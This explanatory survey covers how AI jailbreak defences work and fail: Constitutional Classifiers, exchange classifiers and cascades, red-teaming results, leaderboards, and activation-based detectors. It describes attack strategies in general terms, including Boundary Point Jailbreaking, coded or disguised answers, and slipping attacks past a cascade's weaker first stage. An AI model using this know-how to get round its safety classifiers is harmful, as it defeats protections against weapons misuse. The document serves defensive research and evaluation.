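Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers began as two separate checks. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a list of written rules describing permitted and forbidden subjects. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger,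 developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The output classifier could stop many common jailbreaks because, however strange the prompt, the harmful answer often came out in plain language. The input classifier was partly meant to protect the output classifier, so they trained it to block prompts that tried to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the question. They had therefore anticipated that separate checks could miss harm that is clear only when the prompt and answer are read together.

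They measured how much each part of the defence helped, using a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% after safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question while trying to get it past the classifiers. They added the output classifier last, so the figures don't show how much it would have stopped alone.

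The attackers were about 183 active participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. The most successful attackers often exploited the scoring, either by asking a milder question or by obtaining very long answers that earned points through their length. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the trial didn't show what a usable system could withstand.

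A later version was practical enough to deploy. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that this version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test on chemical-weapons questions. The summary also mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bug bounty, presumably in a later programme, since Sharma and colleagues reported none.

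### The exchange classifier

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two general weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among innocent-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that read the prompt and answer together. The existing input classifier did this well without special training.

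Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get a system to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, language models listed the key information in an unguarded model's answers and gave a jailbroken answer one point for each item it included. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

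| System | Model protected | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The two-stage version is a cascade, which saves computing, and its successor adds a probe on the model's activations.

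Four of the 13 attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found these attacks reported spending 27 hours on average. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours of work.

Participants found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the old system's rate per query, but the counts are small. They found two in 226,000 queries, and the old rate would have produced about four. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The same calculation for both newer systems combined, with seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, gives about 8%. Both calculations treat every query as independent, but one attacker may send thousands of related queries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

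The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to matter little, because the earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. Still, Opus 4 may have refused some requests that Sonnet 3.7 would have answered, or followed some disguised instructions that Sonnet 3.7 would have misunderstood.

The two systems also differed in the size of the model that read the answers. The old system used a smaller model for answers than for prompts. The exchange classifier used the larger model for both, which increased the computation needed by about 50%. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better, so some of the improvement may come from size. A fairer test would have given the old system an output classifier as large as the exchange classifier.

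For the two-stage version, Anthropic changed the rules again. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and gave participants practice questions with their scoring lists. These changes probably helped people find complete attacks but gave them less reason to report partial ones. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight target questions. In the earlier programme with ten questions, only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so replacing half the questions could easily change how many attacks reach the pass mark.

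No participant in the two-stage programme found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's result is therefore little evidence of how the system would hold up against a well-equipped team.

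### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past a classifier may still receive a poor answer, because the model has to decode the question or write its reply in an awkward form while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

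Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the losses are larger than they first appear. The undisguised model scored 49 percentage points above that. The first disguise removed about 85% of this margin, and the second removed about half of it.

Errors also accumulate when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an untrained person needs a correct answer at every step. If there are ten steps and the answers are independent, an accuracy of 74.2% gives a 5% chance of finishing without an error, and an accuracy of 49% gives less than 0.1%. These figures exaggerate the protection, because real attackers can repeat questions and check some answers elsewhere. But they show why a developer might count on the loss of accuracy as part of its defence.

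It is unclear whether that loss will last. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the effect and measured losses of up to 91%. In tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the more capable models lost at least as much as the less capable ones.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy than weaker ones when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used codes, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku could not.

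The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The largest losses in 2025 came from attacks that rewrite the question, such as PAIR. If the rewriting drops part of the question, a more capable model can't restore it. Encoding the question instead preserves it for any model that can decode it.

But an average over 28 attacks can mislead, because deployed classifiers would block most of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran each attack with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that the classifiers protect, and checked whether Anthropic's current exchange classifier flagged the result.

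| Attack | Exchanges that passed the classifier | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Strongest hand-built attack | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| The most elaborate codes | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other attacks | Close to none | Varied |

Hand-built attacks involved some trade-off between getting past the classifier and getting a good answer, which Boundary Point Jailbreaking largely avoided. The method repeatedly tests the protected system from outside and uses the results to find text that changes the classifier's verdict when added to the question. The question stays intact, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. Making that text more effective against the classifier did not reduce the model's accuracy.

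A classifier that reads the prompt and answer together helps when the prompt explains a disguised answer. This attack needs no disguise, so the classifier can read the whole exchange and still misclassifies it. Bassani and Sanchez caused the same kind of failure in published guards by adding a few tokens, although here the attacker had no copy of the classifier.

The rates are rough because they come from only 25 prompts, so 92% means that 23 passed. The accuracy tests also used harmless questions, and the loss may differ on dangerous ones. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked through a longer task that required a series of actions, and several jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The loss caused by disguise may therefore still protect against some complicated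 uses, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### Tests of deployed systems in 2026

Outsiders can test a commercial assistant only as a whole, because they can't switch its classifiers on and off. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested assistants this way for a public ranking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which ran in two separate weeks in June and July.

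Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests in each area. Combinations that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

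| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a newcomer would pay.

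Where a test found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques, the true share could still be up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The automated graders also made the 75% mark harder to reach. In a hand-labelled sample, they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share everywhere, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, and one that worked on 95% would usually score below 75%. In biology they missed about a third, so even a perfect attack would tend to fall short. False alarms were much rarer, at 2.3%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

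The most important limit is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. GPT-5.5 shows how much this can matter. It had no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard, but experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found one for its cyber safeguards. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results may not be for the same system.

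The leaderboard also doesn't show which layer of a system stopped an attack. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the companies also trained their models differently. Timm and colleagues recommend that other developers use filters that take earlier messages into account and can decode common encodings, and that they also monitor the model's reasoning and activations.

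OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) separates the refusals trained into its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, from the classifiers around the model and the later detection of misuse that got through. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite Sol's lower refusal rate, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Sol's classifiers may have blocked what the model itself would have answered, although FAR.AI's attacks were different from OpenAI's.

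For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also lets its monitoring use information from more than one conversation. This should help against users who split a harmful project across several chats.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra two days later, describes how the company tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier test periods, used internal and external testers, and ran new automated attacks. The overview gives no figures for attacks, hours of testing or successful jailbreaks. It supports the claim that Astra is more robust than Sol, but it doesn't support a comparison with Anthropic's red-teaming.

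Anthropic has described a similar mix of tests since it first deployed its classifiers. Its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced for more dangerous models, covers human red-teaming, automated evaluations, a bug bounty and how quickly the company responds to new jailbreaks.

Anthropic's newer systems don't always refuse a flagged request. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026), when the cyber classifiers detect a relevant request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. An attack that the classifiers miss still reaches the stronger model.

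The rules for what the classifiers should block also change between releases. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic began allowing searches for security flaws in source code but still blocked them in compiled programs, according to the security company NeuralTrust. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered the safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Because the rules had also changed, this fall doesn't show whether the classifiers had become better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate work.

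## What screening costs in computing, delay and wrongly refused requests

When a defence interrupts legitimate work, the user bears part of its cost. The operator bears another part, because every check needs processors to run on. It helps to separate four costs:

- Computation is the arithmetic that the processors do for each request, which largely determines the operator's bill.
- Delay is the extra time before the user receives the first word of the answer.
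- Memory is the space that a guard model occupies on the processors, even when it is idle.
- Wrong refusals are the harmless requests that the defence blocks.

A defence can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt while the protected model runs. Wang and colleagues found that this adds little delay for the user, but the operator has to run two models.

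The share of extra computation that a guard adds depends on its size relative to the protected model, so an overhead percentage is hard to interpret without that model's size. Cunningham and colleagues use the approximation that a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, which leaves out some extra work that long texts require. On that basis, a guard with 4 billion parameters that reads every token once adds about 15% to the work of a model with 27 billion parameters, and 50% to the work of a model with 8 billion.

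### Counting the model runs

Some defences run a model many times for each request, and then the number of runs matters more than the size of any guard.

| Defence | Runs for one harmless request | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier on the prompt | One guard pass, one answer | Prompt length |
| Exchange classifier | One guard pass over prompt and answer, one answer | Prompt length and answer length |
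| Erase-and-Check, erasing up to d tokens | d + 1 filter passes, one answer | d times prompt length |
| SAID, with k inferred aims | One summary, k short tests, one answer | Prompt length and number of aims |
| SmoothLLM, with ten copies | Ten answers | Ten times prompt and answer length |

SmoothLLM generates ten answers, returns one and discards the other nine. With a prompt of 200 tokens and answers of 500, the model processes 7,000 tokens instead of 700. The operator can shorten the wait by generating the answers in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. The extra computation grows with the length of the answer, so it is especially large for long documents and computer code.

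The extra computing Erase-and-Check needs doesn't depend on the answer. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 tokens erased (d = 20), it makes 21 filter passes over texts of 100 down to 80 tokens, or 1,890 tokens in total. This is manageable if the filter is a small classifier. However, the heaviest setting in the August 2026 audit erased 198 tokens on average, which would take about 199 passes if tokens were erased one at a time.

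SAID needs k + 2 model runs for an ordinary request, or k + 1 when it refuses, because it doesn't generate a final answer. Chen and colleagues limit each test to 100 tokens, since a refusal usually appears near the start of a reply. Prompts longer than 500 tokens need several summaries, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens needs at least four. In the published procedure, the model completes every test even if it has already refused one, but Chen and colleagues suggest stopping early to save time.

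On average, SAID took 1.04 to 1.34 times as long per generated token as the undefended model on four models, and Intention Analysis took 1.96 to 2.40 times as long. These ratios spread the extra time over the whole answer, so a low ratio can hide a noticeable delay before the answer starts. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and must generate a 20-token summary and a single 100-token test before it answers. The user would wait 2.4 seconds for the first word. A 400-token answer would then take 10.4 seconds in total instead of 8, a ratio of 1.3.

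The measure is also noisy. A perplexity filter had a ratio of 0.90 on Llama 2 and 1.55 on Guanaco, although it does much the same work on both. A filter can't make a model write faster, but Chen and colleagues warn that short refusals can take less time than normal answers. They therefore read the ratio together with the quality scores.

### Waiting for a finished answer

An operator that checks the finished answer before showing it can't display the text as the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, so a user who could have started reading almost immediately waits ten seconds plus the time for the check. For 5,000 tokens of code, the wait is 100 seconds plus the check. The operator could instead show the text straight away and withdraw it if it fails the check, but by then the user may have copied it.

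Checking the answer in batches removes most of this delay. If the system holds back 25 tokens at a time, the user waits about half a second for the first batch, plus the time the guard needs to check it.

Batches could require much more computation, though, because the guard needs the earlier text to judge the new part. For a 500-token answer, a guard that started again from the beginning at each batch would process 25 tokens, then 50, then 75, and so on up to 500, for a total of 5,250. If it did this after every token, the total would be 125,250. Both versions of Constitutional Classifiers avoid the repetition by storing the guard's earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once. The stored calculations take up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

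Screening an answer as it streams also gives the guard more chances to stop a harmless answer by mistake. If a guard made 20 decisions during each answer, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would cut off about 2% of harmless answers. The real share would be lower, because successive decisions use mostly the same text and are far from independent. Developers still have to choose the threshold by its effect on whole answers, because a low false-alarm rate per decision may still interrupt too many of them.

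### Measured delay and memory

Wang and colleagues compared nine guardrails, four of them in two versions. They measured how much each added to the undefended model's average response time and peak graphics-processor memory. For ordinary prompts, the perplexity filter, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added negligible delay, and most of the others added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner and GradientCuff were much slower. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and GradientCuff examines how small changes to a prompt affect the protected model's tendency to refuse.

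The guardrails were ranked by converting each measurement to a score from 0 for the worst of the 13 to 1 for the best. The scores below come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Delay | Memory | Avoiding wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
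| WildGuard | Prompt | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| GradientCuff | Protected model's behaviour | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Three guards were tested both on the prompt alone and on the prompt with its answer. Each was slower when it waited for the answer but wrongly refused fewer requests. WildGuard's false-positive rate was above 10% with the prompt alone and below 5% with the answer as well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context. Their explanation makes sense for these prompts in particular, because the questions look alarming but the answers usually don't. These false-positive rates are also higher than an operator should expect from normal traffic. The worst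 guardrail on OR-Bench flagged 22.1% of prompts, compared with 8.3% for the worst on a set of ordinary instructions.

Checking prompts sometimes shortened the response time for attacks, because when the guard blocks a prompt, the user gets a refusal without waiting for the model to write an answer. This saves an operator very little when attacks are rare.

The memory needed for screening depends mostly on the size of the guard model. At two bytes per parameter, a guard with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, while Prompt Guard, with 86 million, needs less than 0.2 gigabytes. SmoothLLM and GradientCuff need almost no extra memory because they reuse the protected model.

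The comparison didn't measure computation, which delay scores can understate. SmoothLLM's delay score of 0.82 suggests a fairly light defence, but the method has the model answer several copies of each prompt. The protected models were also small, at 8 and 13 billion parameters. A guard that nearly doubles the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model would add relatively little to the memory needed for a model many times larger.

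### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the version of Constitutional Classifiers they considered practical added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They based this on the cost per token of prompts and answers in a sample of real traffic, and assumed efficient caching. Much of the saving over their earlier prototype came from using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of classifiers as large as the model they protected.

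The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is 19 more refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. An increase of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 more refused conversations a day on a service that handles a million.

That rate was partly a choice, because Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on wrong refusals. One limit was that wrong refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns. The rate also depends on the range of forbidden subjects. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

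An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 2% of conversations were about chemistry (an assumed figure) and all the extra refusals fell on them, 19% of those conversations would be affected. That could make the assistant much less useful to a chemistry teacher, even if most users never noticed the increase.

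### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade runs its second stage only on what the cheaper first stage escalates. Let c be the cost of the first stage as a fraction of the second stage's, and let e be the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Then

cost of the cascade / cost of running the second stage on everything = c + e.

In the two-stage system from January 2026, c was about a third and e about 10%. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade needs less than half the computation. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of that total, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

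By this formula, halving the escalated share to 5% would reduce total compute only from 0.43 to 0.38, but halving the first stage's compute would reduce it to 0.27. A first stage that uses a third as much compute as the second can't bring the total below 0.33, however few exchanges it escalates.

Anthropic therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe takes almost no compute to run, so c is close to zero, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold saving in the paper.

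Only part of the reported savings comes from the cascade. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier before it, but updating the second-stage classifier alone had cut compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula gives 2.3, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

The cascade also reduces wrong refusals, because the first stage only escalates suspicious exchanges and the second decides whether to refuse them. The two-stage system escalated about 10% of traffic and refused 0.036%, or about one in 280 of the escalated exchanges. A single classifier that refused everything the first stage flagged would have refused the full 10%.

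### Two easy misreadings of the 2026 figures

Cunningham and colleagues give the costs of four systems in one table:

| System | Computation added, relative to the separate classifiers (%) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

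The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead, not of the protected model's computation. If the older system added 23.7% to that computation, as it did in 2025, the newest one would add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The 40-fold reduction claimed in the paper is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

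The 0.073% refusal rate in the first row and the 0.38% from 2025 both describe systems with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, but the 0.073% comes from a later implementation that protected a different model and had its own rules and thresholds. The 0.38% was also an increase in refused conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.073% as the share of queries refused. A conversation can contain many queries, so if each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation with ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal.

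How much the newest system improves on the original depends on which refusal rate is used for the original. Anthropic says the newest system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries, based on a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the 2026 table, the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about 32%. The newest system refuses more harmless queries than the two systems before it, including 39% more than the two-stage version.

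The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial where its verdicts didn't take effect. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so wrong refusals would have made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. Without labels for the flagged requests, nobody can tell how much lower the rate is.

### Attacks that the second stage never receives

The second stage can only judge what the first stage escalates, so

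share of attacks caught = share escalated × share of escalated attacks that the second stage flags.

If the first stage of a cascade escalates 95% of attacks and the second flags 98% of those, the cascade catches 93.1% and misses 6.9%. Running the second stage on everything would miss only 2%, assuming it still flagged 98% of attacks. Even with a perfect second stage, the cascade would miss the 5% of attacks that the first stage doesn't escalate.

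An attacker who adapts to the system may be able to exploit the cascade, because an attack gets through if the first stage, usually the weaker classifier, classifies it as harmless. Lowering the first stage's threshold makes this harder but sends more traffic to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold in the two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and accepted that about a tenth of all traffic would go to the second stage. That protects against attacks similar to the ones they had collected, but a new kind of attack could score below the threshold without anyone noticing.

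When attacks are rare, checking a random sample of the traffic that the first stage passed is a poor way to find the attacks it missed. If a million requests include 100 attacks and the first stage misses five, a random 1% sample of the passed traffic has only about a 5% chance of including any of those five. Red-teaming is a better way to find such misses, because the testers know which of their own requests were attacks.

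The attacks that the first stage misses depend on the question it is designed to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a different design at OpenAI, where a fast classifier decides only whether the text is about biology, and a second classifier that needs more computing then judges the biology traffic. A plainly worded biology question reaches the second classifier however innocent it seems. The drawback is that every harmless biology question goes there too. An attacker would have to hide the subject as well as the purpose, which a code or an extended metaphor might do.

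A first stage that keeps checking while the model writes has more than one chance to escalate an exchange. If a coded prompt looks innocent, the first stage can still escalate when the answer starts to spell out a forbidden procedure. All three of Anthropic's exchange-based systems monitor both the prompt and the answer, so the multiplication above is too pessimistic if it counts only the first stage's check of the prompt.

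### How much of the cost is a design choice

The amount of computation used for screening is mostly a design choice. In the red-teaming described in the previous section, participants found high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system at about the same rate per query as in the single exchange classifier, though it used less than a fifth of the computation. The counts were small and the rules had changed, so the two systems may not be equally strong. Still, if screening inherently needed that much computation, a cut of that size should have made the defence much weaker. SmoothLLM is different because it takes a vote across several answers, and generating fewer of them weakens the defence.

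Most of the delay is also avoidable. Only a defence that needs one or more complete answers has to make the user wait until they have been generated. The memory a defence needs depends on whether it uses a separate model and how large that model is.

Wrong refusals are harder to remove than added computation. Between the exchange classifier and the newest system, Anthropic cut the added computation by a factor of about 43, while the refusal rate rose from 0.038% to 0.050%. A cascade saves computation by skipping work on easy cases, but it must still decide whether to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. As long as some of these requests score higher than some attacks, any threshold will refuse some harmless requests or let some attacks through. Better training can reduce the overlap, and an operator can soften a refusal by having a weaker model answer instead.

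Not every firm can use the design that needs the least computing, because its first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's activations. A firm that accesses another company's model over the internet can't see those activations, so it has to use a text classifier as the first stage. If that classifier needs a third as much computing as the second stage, the cascade will always need at least a third of the computing required to run the second stage on everything.

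## How detectors read the model's internal signals

A company that runs its own model can build a detector that uses the numbers the model computes while processing text. Three claims support this approach.

Harmful meaning may stay visible in a model's activations when the wording changes. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* takes this as its central hypothesis and argues that jailbreaks produce distinct activation patterns whatever the model goes on to write. Anthropic says that when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations contain patterns that amount to "this seems harmful", even before it forms a response.

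Anthropic claims that reading these signals takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed them. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) make the same claim in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, whose method uses the model's next-token probabilities.

Anthropic also claims that an attacker may trick Claude into a bad answer but would find it much harder to control the model's internal activations. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* makes the narrower claim that its own detector is hard for an attacker to optimise against.

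*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tested the claim about meaning on eight models, some with safety training and some without. For each layer, it collected the activations of every token in every prompt and used tensor decomposition to approximate them as a sum of a few simple patterns. A small classifier then labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or harmless, based on how strongly the prompt showed each pattern. The two groups separated clearly, with similar results across the models.

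The patterns may not represent harm, because jailbreaks also tend to differ from harmless prompts in length and style, and a classifier could use those differences instead. A second experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer had its safety training. Skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak patterns blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved the model's behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Those layers therefore seem to matter for following a jailbreak, although, according to the paper, a layer with a clear pattern need not cause the behaviour.

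### Detectors that measure activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For example, if three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 1, −2 and 2, and b = −3, then z = 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 2, and p is about 88%. A real model has thousands of activations per layer. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples.

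*HiddenDetect* (2025), a detector for models that accept images as well as text, needs no such training. It uses a "refusal vector" r, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to replies beginning with words like "Sorry". The detector takes the activations h at the end of the prompt and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ × ‖r‖).

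A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The detector flags the prompt if the similarity in selected layers is high enough.

How well a detector separates harmful from harmless inputs depends heavily on which layers it reads. In a test on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests written inside images, the two groups were mixed in the early layers and separated most clearly in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful inputs pointed less towards refusal than harmless ones did. The paper reporting this test is inconsistent about which group scores higher in the middle layers, so the evidence that the groups separate is stronger than the evidence that the separation reflects a tendency to refuse.

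*SALLIE* compares a new prompt with about 65,000 labelled examples. In each of several layers, it finds the k examples whose activations are most similar to the prompt's and calculates the share that are malicious. The final score is the average of these shares. If k is 5 and three layers have four, three and five malicious examples among those found, the shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and the score is 0.8.

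*SALLIE* also shows how hard it is to set a threshold in advance. The threshold was chosen to keep false positives below 0.1% on validation data, but the version built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 had a false-positive rate of 0.5% on new text prompts. That rate reflects a handful of errors, because the test had only about 1,000 harmless examples, including images. A test on Gemma 4 E2B, a model not used to design the detector, is more informative. With the original threshold, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Resetting only the threshold for that model raised F1 to 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images.

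Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) follows a prompt through all the model's layers. At each layer, it ranks a stored collection of prompts by their closeness to the new one and records the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts. In an invented example, the nearest harmless prompt to an ordinary question might rank 1, 2, 1 and 1 in four successive layers, because the question is surrounded by harmless prompts. For a jailbreak, the ranks might be 9, 8, 4 and 1, because it starts near openly harmful requests and later moves towards harmless ones. MTK flags sequences that look unlike those of harmless prompts, so it needs no jailbreaks for training. Its designers argue that a detector limited to one layer lets an attacker move the signal to unmonitored layers.

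HiddenDetect, SALLIE and MTK all act before the model answers. They need access to the model's activations. Their stored directions or examples work only with the model that produced them, so each new model needs its own set, even if the method stays the same.

### Comparing gradients

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, introduced a detector that uses the gradients of a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts a given text. It works as follows:

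1. Pair the user's prompt with a reply that agrees to help.
2. Calculate the loss for that reply and its gradients.
3. Compare the gradients for certain "safety-critical" parameters with the typical pattern for jailbreaks.

The method relies on Xie and colleagues' observation that jailbreak prompts produce similar gradients on these parameters, while safe prompts produce different ones. They report that the method, using Llama 2 with no further training, had better detection than the guard classifier Llama Guard on two test sets.

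GradSafe checks a prompt before the model answers, but it needs the model's parameters as well as its activations. It also doesn't fit well with the claim that detection takes almost no extra computation. A model doesn't normally compute gradients when it answers a question, so the operator has to run an extra backward pass through the network, which typically takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass over the same text.

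### Using next-token probabilities

Chen and colleagues' method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), measures the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, defined as the probability it gives to the most likely token. They argue that jailbreaks lower this confidence, either because the prompt makes helpfulness conflict with safety or because it is unlike anything in the safety training. FJD puts a short, encouraging instruction before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks.

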